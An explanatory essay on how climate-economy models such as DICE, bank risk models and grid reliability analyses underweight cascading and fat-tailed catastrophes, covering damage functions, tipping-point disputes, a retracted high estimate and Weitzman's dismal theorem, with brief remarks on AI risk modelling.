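# Why integrated risk models miss cascading catastrophes, and whether AI risk models repeat the error

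## What does it mean for a risk model to miss a cascading catastrophe?

A risk model uses assumptions about what can go wrong to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Governments use integrated assessment models (IAMs), which combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy, to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Banks use risk models to decide how much capital to hold against losses. Researchers have recently started building them for artificial intelligence, for example to estimate how much more harm criminals could do with an AI system's help.

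Critics of the climate and bank models mainly complain that the modellers gave extreme outcomes too little weight and assumed that the economy or the market would absorb a shock and recover. If they are right, the models should do worst on cascades, which are sequences in which one failure causes or worsens others, so that the total harm far exceeds the first loss. The modellers have responded to these criticisms, and some models have erred by overstating harm. Whether AI risk modellers repeat the older mistakes is a newer question. Answering it takes a few ideas from probability and engineering, which an electricity grid illustrates well.

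### Scenarios and expected loss

Much quantitative risk work follows a definition that Kaplan and Garrick developed with nuclear reactors in mind in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). An analyst asks what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form triplets of scenario, probability and harm, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definition to AI. The analyst first maps the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimates likelihood and severity.

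The expected loss summarises the set of scenarios in one number, the sum of each scenario's harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a region has a 50% chance each year of a local power cut costing €1 million, and a 0.1% chance of a region-wide blackout costing €1 billion. The local cut contributes €0.5 million a year and the blackout €1 million, so the expected loss is €1.5 million a year. Two thirds of it comes from an event that most people living there will never see. An analyst who left out the region-wide blackout would understate the risk by a factor of three, and could check the estimate against decades of records without noticing the error.

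Kaplan and Garrick disliked reducing risk to a single number, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same expected loss. They preferred a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of damage. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also calls expected loss insufficient, since a cautious decision maker cares more about the extremes than the average. Both objections are fair, but cost-benefit calculations usually use expected loss, and the example shows that rare events can dominate even the average.

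### Thin and fat tails

How much they dominate depends on the tail, the extreme end of a probability distribution. A tail is thin if probability falls quickly toward zero as outcomes get more extreme, and fat if it falls slowly.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the former options trader Nassim Taleb puts the chance of a value more than 3 standard deviations above the average at 0.00135, and more than 6 at about one in a billion. Doubling the distance from 3 to 6 standard deviations therefore cuts the probability by a factor of about 1.4 million. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) converts such probabilities into waiting times for a trader whose daily losses are normally distributed. The trader would expect a loss beyond 3 standard deviations about once in 741 trading days, and one beyond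 6 about once in four million years.

In a Pareto distribution, a standard fat-tailed curve, the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to 1/x^α. When α is 2, doubling x divides that chance by four. If a loss larger than some size comes once in 741 trading days, a loss larger than twice that size comes about once in 3,000, or roughly every twelve years.

The exponent α also determines how much of the expected loss comes from the tail. For a Pareto distribution, the top fraction p of losses contributes a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total. When α is 2, the largest 1 in 10,000 losses contribute 1% of the expected loss, which an analyst could perhaps ignore. When α is 1.2, they contribute about a fifth. When α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.

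Blackout sizes appear to be fat-tailed. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) reports that analyses of North American data show them following a power law, or Pareto distribution. The exponent is less certain. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) reports that a naive fit to all the data gives an exponent between 0 and 1, which would make the average blackout size infinite, while methods that concentrate on the tail clearly indicate a finite average.

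A fat tail in blackout sizes does not prove that cascades produced it. One line of work derives the power law from how failures spread through a heavily loaded grid. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* instead traces it to city sizes, which follow a similar distribution, so very large cities can produce very large blackouts. A modeller could therefore get the tail right and still be wrong about what to fix.

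### Three ways to black out a region

Picture a region that gets its power over several long-distance lines, and suppose that one evening all of it goes dark.

Perhaps an earthquake destroyed the one big substation that every line runs through. That is a single large shock, where the harm was large because the one thing that broke was important.

Perhaps an ice storm brought down most of the lines within the same hour. No line's fall caused another's, and each would have fallen even if it had stood alone. Engineers call such a storm a common cause, meaning a single condition that makes several parts fail together.

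Or perhaps one line sagged into a tree and tripped (its protective equipment switched it off). Its current shifted to the other lines, the most heavily loaded of them tripped too, and this repeated until every line was off. Only this last blackout is a cascade. In a cascade, the size of the first failure is a poor guide to how much eventually fails.

Real blackouts combine these kinds of failure. Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2008), in *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures*, separate common-cause from cascading failures in much the same way, and note that a common cause can set off a cascade. They also describe escalation, where one failure makes an unrelated one worse. Their example is the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, when nobody confined a line fault before it spread because monitoring software had failed.

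A cascade of failures blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, last updated in March 2026 by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected as the voltage rose. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and cut off the entire national load of both countries. ENTSO-E's expert panel found no earlier case in continental Europe's interconnected grid of generators disconnecting in a cascade as voltage rose, so an analyst working from a list of past European blackouts would not have found this kind of failure.

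### How correct inputs can give a wrong answer

Two assumptions do most of the work in hiding such events, and neither requires anybody to get a measurement wrong.

Two factors are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Assuming independence is attractive because it makes joint probabilities easy to compute. In general, the probability of A and B equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, a rule Paté-Cornell calls essential to any such computation. An analyst who assumes independence can use the probability of B in place of the probability of B given A.

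Grid operators plan for the system to survive the loss of any one key element, a rule that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes as the N-1 criterion, so the danger lies in losing two at once. Suppose each of two lines is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down one hour in 10,000. But if half of each line's outages come from storms that take out both, both are down about one hour in 200. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore underestimate double outages by a factor of about fifty, even with the correct figure of 1% for each line.

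Assuming independence can also overstate risk. If harm follows whenever at least one line is down, assuming independence gives a probability of 1.99%, while accounting for the shared storms lowers it to about 1.5%, because the outages overlap. If each dead line cuts off only its own village, so that the harms add up, the expected loss is the same in both cases. Assuming independence hides a catastrophe when the harm requires several things to fail together, or when joint failures do more damage than the same failures one at a time. Touzet and colleagues complain that the public literature on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between event probabilities.

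Assumed resilience is the built-in premise that growth, markets, defences or institutions keep working during and after a shock. For the grid, this would mean assuming that when one line trips, the others carry on as before. Suppose five lines each carry 85 megawatts and have a capacity of 100. An analyst who makes this assumption might put the harm of one trip at 85 megawatts, a fifth of the supply, even if they know exactly how often lines trip. But the other four lines would have to carry all 425 megawatts between them, and they can carry only 400. Unless the operators cut off some customers in time, those lines trip too and the region loses all its power.

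If each line had been carrying 75 megawatts, the remaining four would have carried the full 375-megawatt load after one tripped, and no customer would have lost power. The analyst's method counts the tripped line's own load as the loss, so it would have overstated the harm. The same method greatly understates the harm when the lines are heavily loaded, but an average over mostly lightly loaded days could make it look accurate.

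Real systems do have some resilience. When Spain and Portugal lost power, the rest of the European grid suffered no significant disturbance, and Digital Substation reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A model in which every fault brought down the whole continent's grid would have been badly wrong. But a model that treats resilience as a constant deserves scrutiny, because a real system's resilience depends on how much strain it is already under.

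### Wrong numbers and wrong structures

Better data can fix a badly measured input, but not these faults. For example, an analyst who thinks a line is down 1% of the time when the truth is 2% can correct the estimate with better data. If the formula leaves out how load moves from one line to another, better data on each line will make the answer more precise without making it correct.

The same distinction applies to these models. An IAM's damage function, which converts a rise in temperature into lost output, may contain a poorly estimated coefficient, or it may lack any way for one loss to cause another. A bank's Value at Risk (VaR), the loss it expects to exceed only with a small stated probability, may be based on too short a price history or on a bell curve that does not fit.

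Physicists have made structural errors too, even with good data and strong reasons to be careful. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the underlying theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which mattered more than anything they had included.

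Can a modeller allow for what the model leaves out? Kaplan and Garrick faced this question from critics of a large American reactor safety study, who said they worried less about the accidents on the list than about the ones nobody had thought of. Their answer was to add one more category, "other", and give it a probability like any scenario. Later modellers call this a leak term. Ord and colleagues go a step further and ask about the chance that the whole argument is unsound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

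P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X given A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. In one example, the report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

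One in a thousand is a reasonable rate to assume for serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, that put the yearly risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion. The analysis took about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Other researchers found a gap in the reasoning after the collider had been running for five years. Their repaired version gave an even lower risk, so finding a flaw does not necessarily mean the risk was underestimated. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below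 10^-40. It is hard to imagine an argument reliable enough to support that number.

The argument's weak point is P(X given not A), which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest part to estimate. Changing their value for it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total to two in a billion, barely above the report's own figure. The argument is a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to correct them.

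The argument is also weaker when the initial estimate is not tiny, as with AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster "very far from tiny". Suppose a model puts the probability of some AI catastrophe at 10%, and there is a 30% chance that the model is structurally wrong. If the probability of catastrophe is 30% when the model is wrong, the overall probability rises to 16%. If it is 1%, the overall probability falls to 7.3%. Doubt about the model therefore cannot by itself show that the risk is higher than the modeller thinks. That requires examining the model's particular assumptions. Which structural assumptions do the climate, finance and AI models share, and does each raise or lower the estimated risk?

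## How do climate-economy models turn warming into losses, and what do they assume away?

Climate-economy models are easy to examine because their equations are public. The most influential is DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the economist William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) presents the DICE-2023 version, which is small enough that a reader can find the line where each assumption enters.

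### From emissions to lost output

DICE represents the world as a single economy that makes a single good. In each five-year step, people consume some of the output and invest the rest.

Barrage and Nordhaus assume that producing $1,000 of output initially emits 0.291 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that this amount falls by about 1.5% a year at first. They add emissions from land use and emissions of other greenhouse gases, then subtract the share that climate policy eliminates.

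A simple climate model turns the remaining emissions into warming. Some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, and this share grows as emissions accumulate because the oceans and land become less able to absorb it. Each doubling of the concentration warms the surface by 3°C once the deep ocean has heated up, which takes a long time.

The damage function comes next. If T is the rise in global average temperature since 1765, in degrees Celsius, the share of output lost is

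Loss = 0.003467 × T².

The loss is 3.12% of output at 3°C, where T² is 9, and 12.5% at 6°C, where T² is 36. Doubling the warming always quadruples the loss, and the curve doesn't suddenly steepen at any temperature.

The output left over for people to consume or invest is

Output = (1 − C) × (1 − Loss) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7.

Here K is capital, L is population, A is productivity and C is the share of output spent on cutting emissions. In the model, eliminating all emissions in 2020 would have cost about 11% of output, while eliminating half would have cost about 1.8%, because costs rise steeply with the share eliminated.

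Finally, a computer searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare across all generations. Later consumption counts for less, partly because later generations in the model are richer. The discount rate averages 3.9% a year to 2100. At that rate, $1 million of damage 80 years from now counts for about $47,000 today.

Under current policies, the model projects 3.8°C of warming in 2100 and a loss of 5.0% of output that year. The policy that maximises welfare lowers these figures to 2.7°C and 2.6%. Governments mostly use such models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the total discounted harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at $61 for 2020 under current policies.

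Of the 3.12% loss at 3°C, 1.62% comes from published studies of climate damage, whose estimates Barrage and Nordhaus pooled. They acknowledge that these studies generally omit extreme events, social unrest, biodiversity loss and ocean acidification. So they added 1% for tipping points, based on a study by Simon Dietz and colleagues, and 0.5% by their own judgement for uncertainty and other missing harms.

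That 0.5% enters the model as a small, certain loss, although it resembles a leak term. A 1% chance of losing half the world's output would have the same expected loss but a much worse tail.

Barrage and Nordhaus call damages the "thorniest issue" in climate economics. They put a "warning label" on their damage formula for large temperature increases because they calibrated it for 1 to 4°C of warming. The 12.5% figure for 6°C is an extrapolation they caution against.

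### Where DICE assumes resilience

The formula for productivity growth depends only on the date, so warming doesn't slow it. Productivity rises by about 9% over the first five-year step and more slowly after that. As a result, world output under current policies grows from $118 trillion in 2015 to $774 trillion in 2100, in 2019 dollars. A 5% loss from an economy that size still leaves people far richer than they are now.

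Damage also reduces each year's output without directly harming the capital that produced it. A storm in the model can lower this year's production, but it can't wreck a port and lower production for the next ten years. Losses last only indirectly, because a poorer world invests less, and this effect is modest. If a 5% loss continued indefinitely and people kept saving the same share of their income, the smaller capital stock would eventually raise the loss to about 7%.

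If warming instead slowed growth from 2% a year to 1.2%, output after 75 years would be about 45% lower than without the slowdown. Whether damage reduces the level of output, as DICE assumes, or its growth rate therefore matters far more than small changes to the coefficient.

*Recalibrating Climate Risk*, a February 2026 report by the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker, criticizes this assumption. It uses Puerto Rico as an example, quoted in Down To Earth's *Climate risks far exceed what traditional economic models assume, new report warns*. Hurricanes Irma and Maria hit the island in 2017, and Hurricane Fiona hit in 2022. Each new storm came before the island had recovered from the previous one, and the power grid got weaker each time. A model that subtracts each storm's damage from an otherwise healthy economy would miss this cumulative weakening.

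The third simplification is to use the global average temperature to represent all the climate conditions people experience. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that this leaves out effects that depend on how fast the temperature changes, and captures cumulative effects such as sea-level rise only indirectly at best. The average can also hide local extremes. The Exeter report cites the Texas winter storm of 2021, which caused an estimated $195 billion in losses after the grid failed but barely affected the global average. Because that storm was a cold spell, it doesn't show that warming will make such disasters more common.

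A function of average temperature can still include the cost of extremes if extremes grow predictably with the average and the underlying studies counted them. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the second condition does not hold.

Two recent papers try to measure the damage that averaging leaves out, with very different results. In a November 2026 working paper, *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner examined the common practice of shifting every day's temperature by the same annual amount. Allowing for seasonal differences raised the estimated damage by about 16%. Neal (2025) added global weather conditions to statistical models of economic growth, which raised the projected loss in 2100 under a high-emissions scenario from about 11% of world output to about 40%. The 16% correction is within the range that modellers already argue about, but Neal's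 is large enough that it would change the policy advice.

### Can the DICE economy collapse?

In *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021) tested the assumed resilience using an earlier version of DICE. They raised its damage coefficient from 0.00236 until the model broke down.

With the damage coefficient set to 0.18236, about 77 times its original value, damage peaked at 98% of output with only 2.3°C of warming, and consumption per person fell below $400 a year. The economy then recovered and resumed growing. In a slightly milder run, it had caught up with the standard forecast by 2500. At 0.19236, the software could no longer find a solution.

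The recovery follows from the equations, which keep productivity and population growing on schedule and everyone employed, so output can outgrow the capital stock. At the worst point, the model's capital was worth 0.05 years of output, compared with 3.36 years in the United States in 2019. It is hard to see how an economy with almost no buildings or machines could rebuild itself.

Keen and colleagues conclude that DICE cannot generate an economic collapse, however bad the damage. But living on less than $400 a year would feel like a collapse, so the model only fails to produce one that lasts. The simulated policymakers also eliminate industrial emissions immediately in these runs, which keeps warming low. The version tested lets the world start removing carbon from the air in 2160, although Keen and colleagues found that taking this option away only delays the recovery.

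Still, I think the experiment succeeds as a test of structure.

A model economy that recovers from a 98% loss would also recover from any smaller one, so its recoveries are no evidence that a real economy would recover. This holds even though 0.18236 is an absurd coefficient that nobody proposes as a forecast.

### Which parts of the economy does the weather reach?

Keen and colleagues also traced where the low damage estimates came from. In a 1991 paper, Nordhaus estimated that about 3% of American output came from sectors highly sensitive to climate, such as farming, 10% from moderately sensitive sectors, and 87% from sectors that warming would hardly affect, including manufacturing, finance and government. Eleven of the 18 studies behind the damage estimates in the 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used the same method of adding up losses in exposed sectors.

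Agriculture makes up around 4% of world output, so an analyst using the sector method would price the loss of half of it at 2% of world output. This ignores the fact that people in the rest of the economy need food to live and work. A grid analyst makes the same mistake when they count only the tripped line's own load as the loss.

Another group of studies compared rich and poor places with different climates today, and used the pattern to predict what warming would do over time. Keen and colleagues object that trade distorts the comparison. Alaska and Florida can both be prosperous because both can buy grain from Iowa, so we can learn little from their prosperity about a world in which Iowa's harvest fails too. The studies used data from places whose troubles were largely independent of each other to predict the effects of a shock that would hit all of them together.

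Connecting the sectors in a model can also lower the estimated loss. General equilibrium models, which represent how industries buy from each other, tend to give lower losses than adding up the sectors separately, because the simulated markets adapt by moving resources to wherever they are most useful. Connections can therefore spread the damage or absorb it, depending on whether the modeller assumes that markets keep working.

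### The dispute over tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small push moves part of the climate system into a different state. Crossing one tipping point can make crossing another more likely. For example, meltwater from Greenland could weaken the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. A smooth damage curve cannot represent this kind of cascade.

Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist, and his colleagues published an influential survey of tipping points in 2008. They considered Arctic summer sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet the greatest threats, with thresholds between 0.5 and 2°C of warming, and wrote that at least five other systems could surprise us before 2100. In 2013, Nordhaus cited the survey in support of a smooth damage function, writing that it had found no critical tipping points with a time horizon of less than 300 years until warming reached at least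 3°C.

Keen and colleagues, who include Lenton himself, call this a serious misrepresentation. They say the 300 years was the time Greenland's ice would take to melt after crossing the threshold, and that the ice could cross it this century. They appear to be right about what the survey said. Nordhaus had a partial defence, because an ice sheet that takes centuries to melt does much of its economic harm centuries from now. But that is a reason to give the harm a low present value, and the calculation should then include that value.

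A 2000 version of Nordhaus's model, developed with Joseph Boyer, did include a catastrophe: a possible shutdown of the Atlantic currents that would cost a quarter or more of world output. They gave it a probability of 0.6% at 3°C of warming and 3.4% at 6°C. Even with a loss of 30%, the expected cost at 3°C would be 0.18% of output. Because they assumed that people strongly dislike risk, they estimated that the world would pay about 1% of its output to avoid it, roughly half of all the damage they counted at that temperature. The size of this catastrophic risk in the model depended on a probability that nobody could measure.

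DICE-2023 takes its 1% for tipping points from *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz et al., 2021), which combined published models of eight tipping points. Together, the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25% in the main estimate, with about a 10% chance of more than doubling it.

Keen, Lenton and others replied in a letter that the result was inconsistent with the science. They objected in particular to the estimate that tipping points would reduce consumption by about 1% at 3°C and only 1.4% at 6°C. It does seem odd that three more degrees of warming, which would cross more thresholds, would add so little. Dietz and his colleagues answered that their estimate was informative, though probably a lower bound because the published literature had not covered some tipping points or many of the ways one could trigger another.

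That answer is reasonable for the paper, but it is less reassuring for DICE, which uses a probable lower bound as its central estimate. Barrage and Nordhaus do, however, include the 1% in a quadratic curve, so their tipping-point loss grows to 4% at 6°C.

Other modellers get much larger effects. A 2016 study by Yongyang Cai, Lenton and Thomas Lontzek put interacting tipping points into a version of DICE, using probabilities from a survey of climate experts. Keen and colleagues report that the social cost of carbon rose more than eightfold. An increase of 25% and one of more than 700% can't both be good central estimates. They differ because modellers make different assumptions about how much harm each event does, how the events interact and how averse to risk society is, and none of these has a settled value.

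### Is the whole approach at fault?

Some critics think better numbers would not fix these models. In *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021) argue that IAMs "in large measure" assume away the risk of catastrophe. Maximising expected welfare requires a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and they think no such list can be made for climate change. If the distribution of outcomes has a fat enough tail, the expected value may not exist, a problem the economist Martin Weitzman made famous.

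Stern and colleagues also object to how the models describe the economy. A standard IAM treats greenhouse gas emissions as the only important market failure. It assumes resilience in the most general way, by supposing that everything else works well or that governments have already fixed it. Stern and colleagues accept that modellers have made progress on damage functions, but believe that a model with realistic markets and structural change would no longer look much like an IAM.

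They also object that the results are extremely sensitive to the details. Plausible changes to the assumptions about damage and technology can move the best policy from Nordhaus's answer to something close to the international targets. This seems correct, but it makes the high estimates unreliable as well as the low ones, because both depend on debatable inputs. Stern and colleagues accept this, and would rather set limits on warming that avoid the worst outcomes than calculate an optimum.

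Barrage and Nordhaus reply that a model exists to give insight into a particular question, and that more detail can make it less useful. A small model lets researchers follow the trade-off between consumption now and later, and vary the uncertain inputs together. This is a good defence of using DICE to study that trade-off, but a weaker one of using its output as the price of a tonne of carbon in government regulations.

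### What 68 climate scientists think

The Exeter and Carbon Tracker report used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements where data are lacking, to find out how far climate scientists agree with the critics. Common Dreams reports that the panel had 68 climate scientists, and Carbon Tracker says they came from 12 countries.

According to Altiorem's summary of the report *Recalibrating climate risk*, there was strong consensus among the scientists involved that current damage functions underestimate the risk. They expected damage at higher temperatures to hit several sectors at once and spread through trade, finance and migration. They also expected uncertainty to grow with warming.

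The report proposes a new damage function that combines several possible curves, calibrated separately at different temperatures, with thresholds for collapse. For scenarios with 3°C of warming, it recommends that central banks use a range of losses from 44% to 88% of output. The low end of that range is 14 times the DICE figure.

Climate scientists are experts on heatwaves, floods and tipping points, so their agreement is good evidence that the models leave out important physical risks. But they have no special expertise in how firms, banks and governments respond. Loss estimates also depend heavily on which experts are asked. When Nordhaus surveyed 19 people, mostly economists, in 1994 about what warming would cost, the natural scientists' estimates were about 30 times as high as those of the economists who worked outside environmental economics. Keen and colleagues dismiss that survey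 because they say it polled non-experts, and an economist could make the same objection to climatologists estimating GDP.

A damage function with a built-in collapse threshold will predict enormous losses once warming gets near it, but we can't tell from the historical record where the threshold is, or whether there is one. Altiorem notes that data on past disasters cannot distinguish between the competing curves. So the 44–88% range is best read as a consequence of taking the scientists' worries seriously, not as a measurement.

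### Testing the models against old forecasts

*When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, presents a way to compare damage functions with what happened.

The IMF regularly forecasts each country's growth for the next five years, but its forecasters have not systematically allowed for changes in the climate. Emmerling and colleagues checked this and found that temperature was linked to actual growth, but generally not to forecasts made a year or more ahead. They therefore treated old forecasts as estimates of the economy without further warming, subtracted the losses that each of nine damage functions implied, and tested whether the results came closer to what actually happened. They used forecasts made from 2010 to 2014 for the years 2011 to 2019.

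The average forecast missed by 6.25% of a country's initial income per person. The best damage function, from a literature survey by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, reduced that error by 5.8%. DICE-2023 reduced it by 1%. The worst function, from a study by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig that implies a social cost of carbon above $1,000, increased the error by 4%. It clearly overstated harm, at least in the short run, predicting shrinking or stagnant incomes in countries such as Canada, Japan and Egypt while they were growing. Over the full five years, though, even this function slightly improved the forecasts.

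The better functions' success is less impressive than it looks because IMF forecasts have been too optimistic since the 1970s, long before most of the recent warming. Any function that predicts losses everywhere will correct some of that optimism, whether or not the climate caused it. Subtracting the average bias reduced the error by 9%, more than any damage function did. Most of the functions' improvement came from getting the global average right, and they did much less to explain which countries fell short of their forecasts.

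The test also provides little evidence about catastrophes, because the world warmed by only about 0.2°C over the period. Under the DICE formula, warming from 0.9 to 1.1°C reduces output by about 0.14%, far less than a typical forecast error of 6.25%. A damage function in which losses jump at 2.5°C could make the same predictions for the 2010s as one without the jump.

Emmerling and colleagues also left out the financial crisis of 2008–2010 and the pandemic years from 2020 to 2023, with good reason, because those shocks would have obscured any effect of the weather. But they acknowledge that climate impacts might matter more in such years, and an economy already under strain is where assumed resilience would fail. The test is evidence against very large losses from small amounts of warming in ordinary times, but it doesn't address rare, extreme losses.

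### The retraction of a high estimate

Another high estimate had problems with its data. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used weather and income records from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how long the damage from a bad year lasts. They concluded that the world was already committed to a 19% loss of income by mid-century, with a likely range of 11% to 29%.

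The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks use to test their resilience. In November 2024, it built the new damage function into these scenarios. According to Altiorem, the estimated loss at 3°C by the end of the century rose from 7–14% of world output to around 30%.

In August 2025, three other researchers showed that removing Uzbekistan, whose regional income figures for the late 1990s contained errors, cut the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. A separate critique argued that Kotz and his co-authors had understated their uncertainty, because neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together and so provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The independence assumption therefore appears even in a study with alarming conclusions.

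Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data and allowed for links between regions. The central estimate of the mid-century loss fell only from 19% to 17%, but the range widened to 6–31%. They judged the changes too large for a simple correction and retracted the paper in December 2025.

One country's bad data changed the end-of-century estimate by a factor of almost three, and a network of central banks had adopted the function within months. People who think climate models exaggerate can fairly point to both facts, but neither shows that the low estimates are right. DICE-2023 projects 2.15°C of warming in 2050 under current policies, which its formula converts to a loss of 1.6%. The corrected figure of 17% is about ten times as high, and even the bottom of the corrected range is well above the DICE estimate.

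### How much could the omissions matter?

Published estimates of the losses from 3°C of warming now differ by more than a factor of ten. The comparison is rough because the estimates don't all measure loss in quite the same way.

| Source | Loss of world output at 3°C | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (2018) | 2.1% | Pooled studies, mostly of exposed sectors |
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 3.1% | Pooled studies, plus 1.5 points for tipping points and omitted harms |
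| Howard and Sterner | About 9% | A different selection and treatment of published studies |
| NGFS scenarios of 2024 | About 30% | The regional study that its authors later retracted |
| Exeter and Carbon Tracker | 44–88% | Judgements of climate scientists, with collapse thresholds |

Barrage and Nordhaus tried the Howard and Sterner figure, which triples the damage, in their own model, DICE. Under the policy that maximises welfare, the social cost of carbon in 2020 rose from $53 to $132, and warming in 2100 fell from 2.7°C to 1.9°C. Higher damage is therefore enough to bring DICE roughly into line with the Paris Agreement, without adding a collapse or changing the model's structure. Neal found a similar fall in optimal warming, from about 2.7°C to 1.7°C, after adding global weather to the estimates behind another IAM.

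The discount rate matters even more. Lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the social cost of carbon from $33 to $429. Discounting is therefore a large part of why some carbon prices are low, along with the omission of catastrophes.

The case that DICE leaves out cascades is strong because it doesn't depend on disputed measurements. In the model's equations, climate damage cannot slow productivity growth, and Barrage and Nordhaus themselves list extreme events and social unrest among the harms that their main sources omit. Including most of the known omissions would raise the estimated loss, but including some would lower it, since statistical studies of bad weather often miss how people adapt over decades by moving, investing or changing what they produce.

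The size of the missing loss is much less certain. Researchers are using data from about 1°C of historical warming to predict the effects of 3°C or more. Altiorem reports that loss estimates at 3°C can differ fourteen-fold, and that more data alone would not close the gap. A government choosing a carbon price today must decide how much weight to give the highest estimates without knowing whether they are right.

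## How much do the worst outcomes change the climate calculation?

One way to account for the highest damage estimates is to average all outcomes, weighting each by its probability. Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that under some common assumptions this average is infinite. He called the result the dismal theorem.

### How the dismal theorem works

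The theorem concerns the value of an extra unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman sets consumption today at 1 and writes C for consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting all climate damage. Economists usually assume that an extra unit is worth more to people who have less, and write its value, the marginal utility, as 1/C^η, where η measures aversion to risk. When η is 2, people who consume half as much as we do today value an extra unit four times as much as we do, and people who consume 1% as much value it 10,000 times as much.

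Nobody knows what C will be, so the analyst averages over the possibilities. It is easier to work with y, the natural logarithm of C, which is 0 at today's level of consumption and falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected value today of one extra future unit is

E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy,

where f(y) is the probability density of y and β is a discount for time. The term e^(−ηy) is 1/C^η written in terms of y.

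If y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the answer is finite and equals β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2). Marginal utility grows exponentially as y falls, but the bell curve's probabilities shrink faster.

Weitzman's crucial step is to admit that the analyst doesn't know s. They have to infer it from n observations, which could be the findings of n studies, and from a prior belief that doesn't rule out large values. Each possible s gives a different bell curve, and the forecast is a weighted average of them all. The very wide curves get little weight, but they supply nearly all the probability of extreme outcomes. The average is a Student-t distribution:

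f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n + k)/2).

Here v is the sample variance, and k is larger if the analyst was more confident beforehand that s is small. With plenty of data, the curve looks almost exactly like a bell curve in the middle, but far from the centre it falls only as fast as the power law 1/|y|^(n + k).

The integral diverges because exponential growth eventually outpaces power-law decay. With η = 2, n + k = 10 and constants ignored, the probability density times the marginal utility is about 0.002 at y = −5, 0.05 at y = −10 and 23,000 at y = −20. This product keeps rising as y falls, so the area under its curve is infinite. More evidence raises n, so the product starts to rise at a more negative y, but no finite amount of evidence prevents the rise.

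The example also shows that the problem starts at extremely low levels of consumption. At y = −5, people consume 0.7% of what they do today. At y = −20, they would consume two billionths of it, but they would have died long before consumption fell that far.

### Is the infinity real?

The theorem holds only if marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, y has a fat-tailed distribution, and the analyst knows of no ceiling on the damage. Marginal utility does not have to follow the exact formula 1/C^η.

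In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus describes the conditions as limited. His discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), gives the example of an asteroid that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If marginal utility has no limit, the world should pay even if the chance of an impact is 1 in 10^20. But real societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

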